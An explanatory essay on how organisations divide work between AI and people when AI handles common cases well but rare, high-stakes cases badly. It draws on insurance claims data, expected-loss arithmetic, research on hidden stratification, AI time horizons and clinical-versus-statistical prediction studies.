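# Dividing work between AI and people when AI handles typical cases well and rare, high-stakes cases badly

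## Typical cases, rare costly cases, and who handles them

An organisation that brings AI into a job has to decide which cases the AI handles and which a person handles. This is hardest when the AI does well on the common cases but badly on a few where a mistake has serious consequences. An insurance claims desk handles both kinds. In the United States, employers carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages of people hurt at work. Most claims are alike, with an injury such as a cut hand or sprained wrist, some physiotherapy invoices and a return to work. The adjuster, the employee who decides what the insurer pays, checks the papers against the policy and pays the claim.

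"Mega claims" of more than $2 million made up less than 0.1% of workers' compensation claims in each year from 2001 to 2021 yet accounted for over 2% of losses, according to PropertyCasualty360's *20 year study the state of mega claims in workers compensation* (2024). Using a threshold of $1 million, NCCI (2024), the council that collects US workers' compensation data, counted between 28 and 50 large claims for every 10,000 in which the worker missed time from work. Insurers recognise nearly all the mega claims for burns and electric shocks within 18 months of the start of the policy. Many others grow slowly. Only about 40% of all mega claims have passed $2 million by that point, and 82% after ten and a half years, as Insurance Journal's *Workers’ Comp Mega Claims Total $1B-Plus Yearly, Multiagency Study Shows* (2024) reported, so an adjuster can be handling a future mega claim while it still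 looks like an ordinary back injury.

The size of a claim is only a proxy for the cost of a mistake on it, because the loss totals combine what the insurer would have paid anyway with what mishandling added. An insurer that handles a spinal injury claim perfectly still pays millions. A specialist referral that comes six months late, or a wrongful denial that ends in court, adds to that amount.

A *modal task* is a task, or part of one, made up of the most common cases, where the usual answer is right. The name comes from the mode, the most frequent value in a set of data. A *right-tail task* is a task, or part of one, made up of rare cases where a mistake would do far more harm than usual. If an insurer plotted a year's claims by how much a mistake on each would cost, nearly all would cluster at the left and a few would trail off to the right. Both terms are convenient labels with no founding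 text. A *typical case* is a single case from the modal part. A *rare case* is a single case from the right tail, so the phrase always means a case that is high-stakes as well as uncommon.

Most jobs include both typical cases and rare, high-stakes ones, and so do most of the tasks within them. An adjuster who reviews treatment requests may approve forty that hardly need reading before reaching one where the wrong decision would leave a patient without the use of a leg. Even within a single claim, paying the pharmacy bill is typical work, while agreeing on a lump sum that ends the insurer's duty to pay for future care may not be.

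Stakes also vary within fields when people use AI in practice. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to sort 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude by whether the user could undo the result, who would see it, and how much damage an error could do. Legal and financial guidance ranked as the most critical of nine fields, but only about 24% of its conversations reached the top, high-stakes tier, so a single rule for the whole field would fit some part of it badly.

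The commercial incentive to use AI comes from typical cases. Lemonade, a consumer insurer, reported in its *LMND Shareholder Letter Q4 25* that its cost per claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025, and credited AI for much of the fall. This average mostly reflects typical claims, because most claims are typical.

### Rare, difficult and costly

Two more common terms have related meanings. Engineers use *edge case* for an input at the limits of what a design allows for, and many edge cases are harmless. The *long tail* refers to the many kinds of case that are each uncommon but together add up to a lot. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from chest X-rays. Of the 79 conditions studied, a group of 12 accounted for less than 60% of the positive findings, so the other 67 accounted for more than 40%. A radiologist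 therefore sees uncommon conditions every working day, though seldom the same one twice in a row. Mega claims differ from the long tail in that they are rare even in total.

The *long-tail hypothesis* is that people keep an advantage over AI on cases that are individually rare. It concerns only frequency. Agarwal and colleagues ordered diseases by prevalence and did not measure how much a missed diagnosis would harm the patient, so evidence for or against the hypothesis is only indirectly relevant to right-tail tasks.

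A case can be rare, difficult or high-stakes without being the other two. A claim from a worker who has moved abroad may turn up once a year, but it only needs an address in a different format, and a mistake would do little harm. Adjusters face the question of whether a warehouse worker's sore back comes from the job or from age every week. Doctors disagree on the answer, but the sums are often small. A pilot lowers the landing gear with one lever on every flight, and forgetting to do it can wreck the aircraft.

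Rarity, difficulty and stakes matter for different reasons when someone decides on *delegation*, which means giving AI the work on a case, with or without a later check by a person. When a type of case is rare, the AI has few examples to learn from, its testers have few chances to find its errors, and people get little practice too. Difficulty makes an error more likely, and higher stakes make it more harmful. The *expected loss* is the chance of an error times the harm it would do, added up over all cases. Rare, high-stakes cases are troublesome because errors do great harm and both the AI and people have little experience with them. These cases need not be especially hard for someone who recognises them.

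*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) surveyed American crowdworkers on 100 tasks and measured difficulty and risk separately. Respondents wanted less AI on tasks that required social skill or creativity, which the survey counted as parts of difficulty. Their ratings of risk, which covered accountability, uncertainty and the impact of failure, had no statistically significant link with how much they would delegate. The survey predates today's chatbots and collected only about five answers per questionnaire for each task, so it is weak evidence of people's views today.

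People's behavior in 2026 looks more careful. Shao and colleagues found that conversations grew from 6.5 turns in the lowest-stakes tier to 12.4 in the highest, while the share of users who took the AI's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. Of the conversations with a task they could rate, 12% were high-stakes, so high-stakes work is not always rare, at least among the tasks people bring to a chatbot.

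"Right tail" is also used in the opposite sense, for the most valuable results instead of the most damaging ones. In venture investing, songwriting or basic research, most attempts are worth little, but one outstanding result makes up for all the others. A bad attempt does little harm, and the question is whether AI can ever produce a brilliant one. On a claims desk, the right tail is the most damaging outcomes, and a decision on a spinal injury only has to avoid disaster.

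### Ways of dividing the work

Five arrangements cover most of what organisations do.

| Arrangement | On a typical claim | On a rare claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | AI decides | AI decides, and nobody looks |
| AI drafts, a person approves | The person signs the draft | The person signs or rejects the draft, and has to notice that this one needs longer |
| AI handles some cases and hands over others | AI decides | A person decides, provided the AI passes the claim on |
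| A person works, AI advises | The person decides, with suggestions to hand | The person decides, with suggestions that may be wrong |
| A person alone | The person decides | The person decides |

The third arrangement needs a *routing rule*, which determines whether AI or a person handles each case. A *handover* occurs when a case passes from AI to a person. Lubars and Tan's coarser, four-step scale combines approval and handover in one step, "human in the loop". The two are worth separating because they fail differently. A person who approves every draft sees every rare case, and safety depends on that person's attention. Under a handover system, the person sees only the cases the routing rule selects, so a rare case that the rule classifies as typical never reaches anyone.

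Chatbot users mostly stay in charge. Shao and colleagues classified 72% of conversations as led by the person with the AI assisting, and 18.2% as ones where the AI does all or nearly all of the work. The AI-led share was highest for jobs such as making presentation slides (58.7%), where a user can spot an error and fix it easily. These figures probably understate how much people delegate outright, because they come from ordinary chat and leave out Anthropic's agent products, which carry out longer pieces of work on their own.

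Insurers are vague about how they divide work between AI and people. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re leaves decisions with the people who oversee its AI. It also cites a World Economic Forum account of AI agents that process claims "autonomously under human oversight". Those words could describe a manager who signs every claim, one who sees only the claims that the AI passes on, or one who glances at monthly totals. This vagueness causes problems. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of how such collaborations go wrong, traces many later failures to an initial division of labour that left authority unsettled or reduced the person's role to clicking a button.

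### The Fitts list and its critics

Psychologists were working on the problem long before modern AI. In 1951 a group of ten led by Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on what people should do in future air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) set out four possibilities: fully automatic control, automatic control monitored by a person, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and control by people with better equipment. It then listed what people and machines each did better.

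People, by their account, surpassed the machines of the day in six respects:

- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively (drawing general principles from many observations)
- exercising judgement

Machines surpassed people in five:

- responding fast and applying force smoothly
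- performing routine, repetitive tasks
- holding information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively, which includes calculation
- doing many things at once

Under "judgement", Fitts and colleagues argued for people largely because of unusual events. They wrote that a controller may face an emergency that is not quite like any earlier one, and that a well-trained controller can draw on similar experiences. They knew of no machine that could do this. The idea that machines should handle routine cases and people the exceptions is therefore at least 75 years old.

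Some of the doubts about dividing work this way are also old. Fitts and colleagues, who listed in 1951 what people and machines each do better, cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and computers have since taken over much of what the list assigned to people. Schneier, in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, expects AI eventually to surpass even human-AI teams on fact-based tasks, which would leave people with judgements where values conflict. Fitts and colleagues also doubted that people could monitor an automatic system and take over when it failed, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later made famous as one of the "ironies of automation".

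Later critics objected to the method itself. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects their objections. In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted every fact on such lists but rejected the comparison, arguing that once a designer describes people in terms that suit machines, the logical result is to remove people from the design. Others complained that the list has no place for tasks that neither people nor machines do well, which is a problem if rare cases are among them. Hancock and Scallen argued that designers never know enough about future situations to describe every task in the list's terms. William Rouse asked why a function should belong to only one performer when either might do it acceptably, depending on the moment.

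Dekker and Woods (2002) made the most sweeping attack on lists of this type in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. (MABA-MABA, a nickname for such lists, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automation changes the work that remains, so a designer cannot give one task to a machine and expect the others to stay the same. On a claims desk, for example, an adjuster who stops seeing ordinary back injuries may become worse at recognizing an unusual one. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work well together.

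De Winter and Dodou reply that a designer can use Fitts's list, but not theories of partnership, however sensible, to decide whether to automate a given function. The list also still describes fairly well what industries have automated. Fitts himself was less committed to it, and by 1962 he was calling the attempt "trivial and somewhat misleading".

For typical and rare cases, the deeper problem is that the list sorts work by function rather than by case. "Exercising judgement" is one entry, but an adjuster exercises judgement on both the sprained wrist and the spinal injury. Rouse's objection is the most relevant here because it allows the division of work to vary from case to case. Whether or not lists are useful, someone must still choose the arrangement and write any routing rule it needs.

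There are three competing views on how to divide the work. One is that AI should decide alone wherever that lowers total losses, even if some of its rare errors are terrible. Another is that AI should handle the typical cases and pass the rest to a person. The third is that people should make every consequential decision, using AI as an adviser at most.

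## Why average performance is a poor guide to delegation

Most comparisons of AI with people start from accuracy, the share of cases that each gets right. Accuracy treats every error alike, so a mishandled spinal injury counts the same as an overpaid pharmacy bill. Comparing expected losses avoids this, and the easiest way is to take one kind of case at a time and then add up:

*Expected loss = number of cases × the sum, over every kind of case, of (share of cases × error rate × cost of an error)*

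Suppose an organisation handles 10,000 cases, of which 100 are rare. In this invented example, AI gets 0.5% of typical cases and 30% of rare ones wrong, while a person gets 3% and 10% wrong. An error costs 100 on a typical case and 50,000 on a rare one.

| | Typical cases (9,900) | Rare cases (100) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: expected errors | 49.5 | 30 | 79.5 |
| AI: expected loss | 4,950 | 1,500,000 | 1,504,950 |
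| Person: expected errors | 297 | 10 | 307 |
| Person: expected loss | 29,700 | 500,000 | 529,700 |

AI is right 99.2% of the time and the person 96.9%. AI makes about a quarter as many errors, but they cost nearly three times as much in total. Compared with the person, AI saves 24,750 on typical cases but loses 1,000,000 through 20 extra errors on rare ones.

The result would reverse if AI's error rate on rare cases fell below about 10.5%. AI would then be the cheaper choice for the whole job, even though the person would still be slightly better on rare cases. The result would also reverse if an error on a rare case cost less than about 12 times as much as an error on a typical case. Improving the AI on typical cases would hardly help, because even perfect work there would remove only 0.3% of its losses. The decision depends almost entirely on the error rate on rare cases and the cost of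 those errors, which are usually the figures organisations know least well.

### Weak subgroups inside a good score

Developers estimate a system's error rate with a test set, a collection of cases with known answers kept out of its training data. A random test set of 1,000 cases from the example would contain about ten rare ones. AI would get about three of those wrong, along with about five typical cases, and the developers would report 99.2% accuracy. They could find the 30% error rate on rare cases only if someone had labeled those ten as a separate group.

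Often nobody has labelled the cases an AI handles badly as a separate group, so its average performance can hide those failures. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples was pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, through the patient's side. In a large public collection of chest X-rays, about 80% of the images with a pneumothorax also showed a drain, but the labels recorded only the pneumothorax.

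A neural network was scored on how often it rated an X-ray with the condition above one without it, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a drain, and 0.77 on patients without one. A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis, so the network did worse on the patients for whom a diagnosis would have been most useful. The overall score was a correct average, but four-fifths of the positive cases were patients with drains, for whom the network's answer hardly mattered.

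Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to look for such groups. Experts can label the subgroups in advance, which takes a lot of work and only covers groups they think of. They can also look for a pattern in the system's errors, if the test set contains enough errors to show one. An algorithm can sort the cases into clusters, though it may miss a group that matters medically but looks much like the rest. All three work best on subgroups that are already well represented in the data. Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, applies Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" to AI harms that are extreme and hard to predict, though easy to explain afterwards. If no one has imagined such an event, experts can't label a subgroup for it in advance.

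### Why past losses look too small

Suppose the organisation tries AI on 100 cases and records the losses from its errors. In the example, 0.3% of all cases are rare ones that AI gets wrong, so about 74% of such trials would contain none of these errors. The average loss in those trials would be around 0.5 per case, while the true average is about 150. In the other 26%, at least one such error would push the average to 500 or more. The estimates would be correct on average across many trials, but the organisation runs only one, and its estimate will probably be far too low.

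Real costs make this worse because they are not all 50,000. Costs have a *heavy tail* when extreme values are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. Suppose that whenever a cost threshold doubles, the number of errors at or above it falls to 42% of what it was (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.25). The worst 1% of errors then cause about 40% of all losses, and the worst 0.1% cause about 25%. Nine out of ten random samples of 100 errors contain none of that worst 0.1%, so an organisation could study 100 errors carefully and still leave out a quarter of the expected loss.

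Costs can also take years to appear, as they do with most mega claims, so an insurer that judges its AI after one year will greatly underestimate the cost of some mistakes.

### How little a clean record proves

Many organisations have no serious errors to average, because none has happened yet. A clean record is evidence of a low error rate, and how strong that evidence is depends on the number of cases. If the error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, a clean run of 500 would happen less than one time in 20.

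An upper limit of 0.6% on the overall error rate does not rule out a much higher rate on rare cases. If only five of the 500 cases were rare, the AI has been tested on rare cases only five times. The approximation is poor for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 45% for the error rate on rare cases. The AI in the example, which fails on 30% of rare cases, would handle all five correctly about one time in six.

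An AI would have to handle 29 rare cases in a row without an error to show that its error rate on such cases is below 10%. If one case in 100 is rare, that would take about 2,900 cases in all. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 rare cases in a row without an error, or nearly 30,000 cases in all. An organisation can shorten the wait by testing the AI on rare cases from its past records, but this covers only the kinds of case the organisation has already seen. These figures also assume that the cases are independent, and an insurer would learn less about the AI from thirty claims from the same factory accident than from thirty unrelated ones.

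*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. At the time, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

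The fleet of 100 cars is a 2016 figure, and a fleet of 3,000 would cover the 275 million miles in five months. The required mileage is still the same, though, and miles driven with old software count towards it only if the new software drives in much the same way. Kalra and Paddock also showed that more common events need much less evidence, with 3.9 million injury-free miles enough for injuries. The injury rate can stand in for the death rate only if driverless cars have the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers.

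### Gans's model of uneven reliability

Researchers use the term *jaggedness* for an AI system's tendency to answer one question well and then fail on another that looks almost the same. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, offers an explanation for this pattern in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He treats the decision to use such a system as a problem of missing information, because users can find out its average quality but not its reliability on the task in front of them.

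The model places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes along the line in small random steps (a Brownian motion), so the further apart two tasks are, the more their answers tend to differ. The AI has correct answers at points scattered at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. For any task in between, it makes the best available guess by drawing a straight line between the two nearest points. For a task at *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

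(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at either point and largest halfway between them. A user who relies on the AI gains 1 − (error / *q*), where *q* is how much error the user can tolerate, and a user who does without it gains nothing. *q* is low when the stakes are high or the answer is hard to check.

The average error within a gap of length *X* is *X*/6. Across all tasks, the average error is 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) you would get by putting the average gap length, 1/λ, into that formula. This is because a long gap contains more tasks than a short one, so a randomly chosen task is likely to fall in a long gap. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates it with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot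 is 6.8 metres. A walker who can safely accept an average of at most 6 metres should stay off, even though the average span of the bridge is below that limit.

Gans's main result follows from this. A "blind" user, who knows only the AI's average reliability, should adopt it only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). A naive calculation from the average gap gives half that threshold. A larger model has more known points, which lowers the error everywhere, but the relative spread of the gaps stays the same. With twice as many supports, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres, and 80% of the walk is still on the long ones. Average scores can therefore improve steadily while users keep meeting surprising failures.

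Users who can see how reliable the AI is on each task do much better, because they can use it where the error is small and avoid it elsewhere. They always gain something, even from an AI that users without this information should reject. When the AI is worth exactly nothing to those without the information, it is worth about a third as much as a perfect AI to those who have it, according to Gans's formula. An average can therefore also mislead people into rejecting a tool that would serve them well on many tasks. Users can learn from experience where an AI is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once.

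Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to rare cases. First, it assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the line. On a claims desk, most tasks are sprains and cuts, which are probably the cases on which the AI has the most data. Users there would meet the gaps less often than in the model, and the doubling of the error would not carry over. Second, the model applies the same *q* to every task, so a mistake on one task is no more serious than the same mistake on another. The model explains why error rates are uneven, but differences in harm between tasks would have to be added. As a practical remedy, Gans suggests publishing the results for the worst group of tasks, or for tasks far from the training data, next to the average.

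### Errors that are costly to check or open to attack

In Gans's model, the gaps shrink as AI improves. But Chawla, Singh and colleagues argue in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* that even an AI equally able at every task would be more useful for some tasks than others, because some of its errors would be harder to find and attackers could deliberately provoke errors on some tasks.

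Checking time and attackers both change the expected loss. If an expert can check a result only by redoing the work, the check uses up the time that the AI saved. Attackers make the error rate depend on what they know. For example, a claims AI might misread one unusual kind of medical certificate. This flaw costs almost nothing while such certificates turn up twice a year, but a fraudster who discovers it can submit them every day. The share of such cases and the error rate on them then both rise, and neither increase could have been predicted from an earlier average.

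Chawla and colleagues asked six AI models to rate 609 tasks in 27 computer occupations, taken from a US government catalogue of jobs. The models rated each task from 0 to 5 for the time or money an expert would save by working with AI, after allowing for the time or money spent on checking, and for the added risk of harm. Six human experts verified a subset of the ratings. Average ratings by occupation ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 for savings and more widely, from 1.50 to 4.16, for risk. Health informatics specialists and document management specialists had almost the same savings ratings (3.71 and 3.74) but quite different risk ratings (3.58 and 2.69).

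The ratings also varied within occupations. Most document management tasks were rated low in risk relative to their savings, but for guarding the security of stored documents, the risk outweighed the benefit. Most of the models flagged both security and deliberate misuse as concerns for all 74 high-risk tasks. Among the low-risk tasks, most of the models flagged security for 46% and deliberate misuse for 12%.

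This evidence reflects what AI models and a few experts believe, since nobody in the study observed a real failure or attack. The occupation scores are averages that give less weight to tasks workers rarely do, so a rare but dangerous task barely affects them. Chawla and colleagues call their method an optimistic baseline for roughly this reason. The paper's argument about attackers is stronger and does not depend on the ratings.

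### What time horizons leave out

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is an average too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the task's length. The *time horizon* is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was then using. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

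An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI can complete at a given success rate. METR (2026) warns that a horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, since some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons were roughly five times shorter at 80% than at 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%, a much wider gap, though METR corrected a mistake in its calculations the following month.

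METR says it gives no figure for 99% success because testers would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. Extending METR's curve for GPT-5 to 98% would give a horizon of roughly one minute, but the curve is a poor basis for estimating performance at the high success rates that rare cases require. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, a pattern the smooth curve misses.

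A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that an AI always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This is close to the situation that Gans describes. Users could rely on GPT-5 for the first third if they could recognise those tasks, but knowing only the 50% average would not help them do so.

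METR's original tasks were also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers a computer could check. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on them. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

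Results from inside an AI laboratory are just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how far coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That figure is a poor guide to either of two specific kinds of work, since the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

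*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that at 80% success, time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because Naam infers the benchmark figures from a general index of capability and compares two different sets of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time in METR's data changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's measure is therefore good evidence that AI is improving fast, but weaker evidence of how long a task AI can handle today, which is what an organisation needs to know when it delegates.

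Time horizons also don't measure how much damage a failure would do. Every failed task counts once, and a task's length is a poor guide to its stakes. For example, lowering an aircraft's landing gear takes a pilot a few seconds, but forgetting to do it can cause a crash.

### When an average is enough

The short essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) observes that people who judge AI by its best results see fast progress, while those who judge it by its worst see slow progress, because every model so far makes basic mistakes somewhere. Whether the best or worst results matter more depends on the work. A mathematician who can check proofs easily needs only one correct proof, so a hundred failed attempts do little harm. The worst result matters most when a single failure can be catastrophic and irreversible.

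The essay also warns against treating worst-case performance as the safe standard for every task. By the time an AI matches people on its weakest task, it will be far ahead of them on most others, and an organisation that waits until then gives up all the benefit in the meantime. This objection is fair where the organisation can separate the tasks and keep AI away from the ones it does badly. In the 10,000-case example, refusing AI on typical cases would cost 24,750, which is small compared with the losses on rare cases but would be large if typical errors were expensive. The essay accepts that the gains will be limited where a job combines things AI does well and badly and can't be divided.

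Average performance is a good guide to delegation when errors are minor, reversible and independent of one another. If every error does about the same small amount of harm, the expected harm is proportional to the error rate, so the more accurate performer also does less harm. Reversible errors do little harm as long as someone notices them in time to undo them. An insurer that overpays a pharmacy by $12, for example, can recover the money when it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month.

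Independence is the easiest of these conditions to overlook because it does not affect the average. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of 10,000 typical cases a year. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 80 to 120 errors in nearly every year and set money aside for them. Now suppose instead that the AI makes no errors except in one year out of 100, when a software fault makes it get every case wrong. The long-run error rate is still 1%, but the insurer has, on average, 99 years without errors for each year with 10,000. Copies of one AI system can all make the same mistake in the same week, which different adjusters seldom do.

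## The view that AI should decide alone wherever total losses are lower

Some people would always decide whether to delegate to AI by comparing expected losses. They think that if AI working alone would do less total harm than a person or any combination of the two, it should decide every case alone, including rare ones. They accept that a few of the AI's errors may be terrible and that a person would have avoided some of them, but argue that a patient who loses the use of a leg through an adjuster's mistake is no better off than one who loses it through a machine's. Some critics object that somebody has to be responsible for such decisions, and that adding up losses leaves out this reason for human control.

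Under this rule, the work sometimes goes to a person. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the person would decide, because their total losses were about a third of the AI's.

Supporters of this view also doubt that people handle rare cases as well as others assume. Gerras and Hill (2025), who teach at the US Army War College, call it a dangerous assumption that human intuition is superior in high-stakes military decisions. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a fairly predictable environment, repeated practice, and quick, clear feedback. War seldom meets these conditions. Mega claims seldom do either, because an adjuster may see only a few in a career and their outcomes can take ten years to emerge. Gerras and Hill want researchers to test whether AI can do better, which is a more modest proposal than putting it in charge now.

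A person who checks the AI's work can also add errors. Take a decision with two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a treatment. Suppose AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the checker overrides a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. The check removes *ec* errors and adds (1 − *e*)*f*, so it lowers the error rate only if

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

If AI is wrong 1% of the time, a human checker reduces errors only if they are more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Someone who catches 80% of the AI's errors but overturns 2% of its correct answers would raise the error rate from 1% to about 2.2%. On cases where AI is wrong 30% of the time, the required ratio is only about 2.3. The ratio also falls from 99 to about 2 at the 1% error rate if the errors the checker removes do 50 times as much harm as the ones the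 checker adds. The argument against checking is therefore strong for typical cases and much weaker where AI is unreliable or its errors are unusually harmful.

### Statistical rules against expert judgement

Psychologists have compared experts with fixed rules for almost a century. In *clinical* prediction, an expert weighs the facts in their head. In *statistical* or *mechanical* prediction, a formula or table combines them the same way every time. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess tallied 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, as favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on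 parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He scored one study for the experts, but later critics corrected its statistics. With that correction, the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Science* that nearly 100 comparisons had produced much the same result.

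The largest of these reviews covered 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl counted a clear win when the gap between formula and expert was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. The eight had no obvious feature in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of this review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average.

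The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, turned these results into a "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling": given the same evidence, a statistical rule predicts social outcomes at least as reliably as experts do, and usually more reliably. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had more information than the statistical rule but still seldom predicted more accurately.

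This is good evidence that experts overrate their judgement in typical cases. It is weaker evidence about rare ones, because hit rates and correlations don't weight cases by how harmful a mistake would be. Grove and Meehl also left out some studies in which experts could decline to predict, since the experts might have skipped the hardest cases. That made the comparison fairer, but it means the totals can't show how well a formula and an expert would do if they divided the cases between them. A formula with 21 inputs is also much simpler and more predictable than a modern AI system.

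### The broken leg

The best-known argument for overriding a formula comes from Meehl's own book. Suppose an equation based on a professor's age, academic subject and introversion gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, anyone sensible would predict that he will stay at home. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it contained few or none.

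Adjusters also face broken-leg cases. A model might predict from a worker's age, job and injury that a sprained back will heal in six weeks. The adjuster then hears on the phone that the worker has lost feeling in both feet, which can be a sign of nerve damage at the base of the spine. If the model has no field for what people say on the phone, only the adjuster can use this fact. The Golden Rule doesn't cover such a case because the adjuster and the model no longer have the same evidence.

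Meehl nevertheless thought that experts should seldom override the formula. A broken leg justifies an override because it is easy to verify and nearly everyone agrees on how it affects a person's movements, whatever their age or temperament. The exceptions that clinicians claimed to see mostly rested on something else, such as a theory about what a patient's dream revealed. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to override find too many exceptions, so their overrides introduce more errors than they correct. They suggested that experts might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but noted that nobody had tested this properly.

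### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the effects of judges overriding an algorithm. They examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic US city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The law required the judges to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

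A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict equally well, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. But nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the results of judges who released more people to estimate how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

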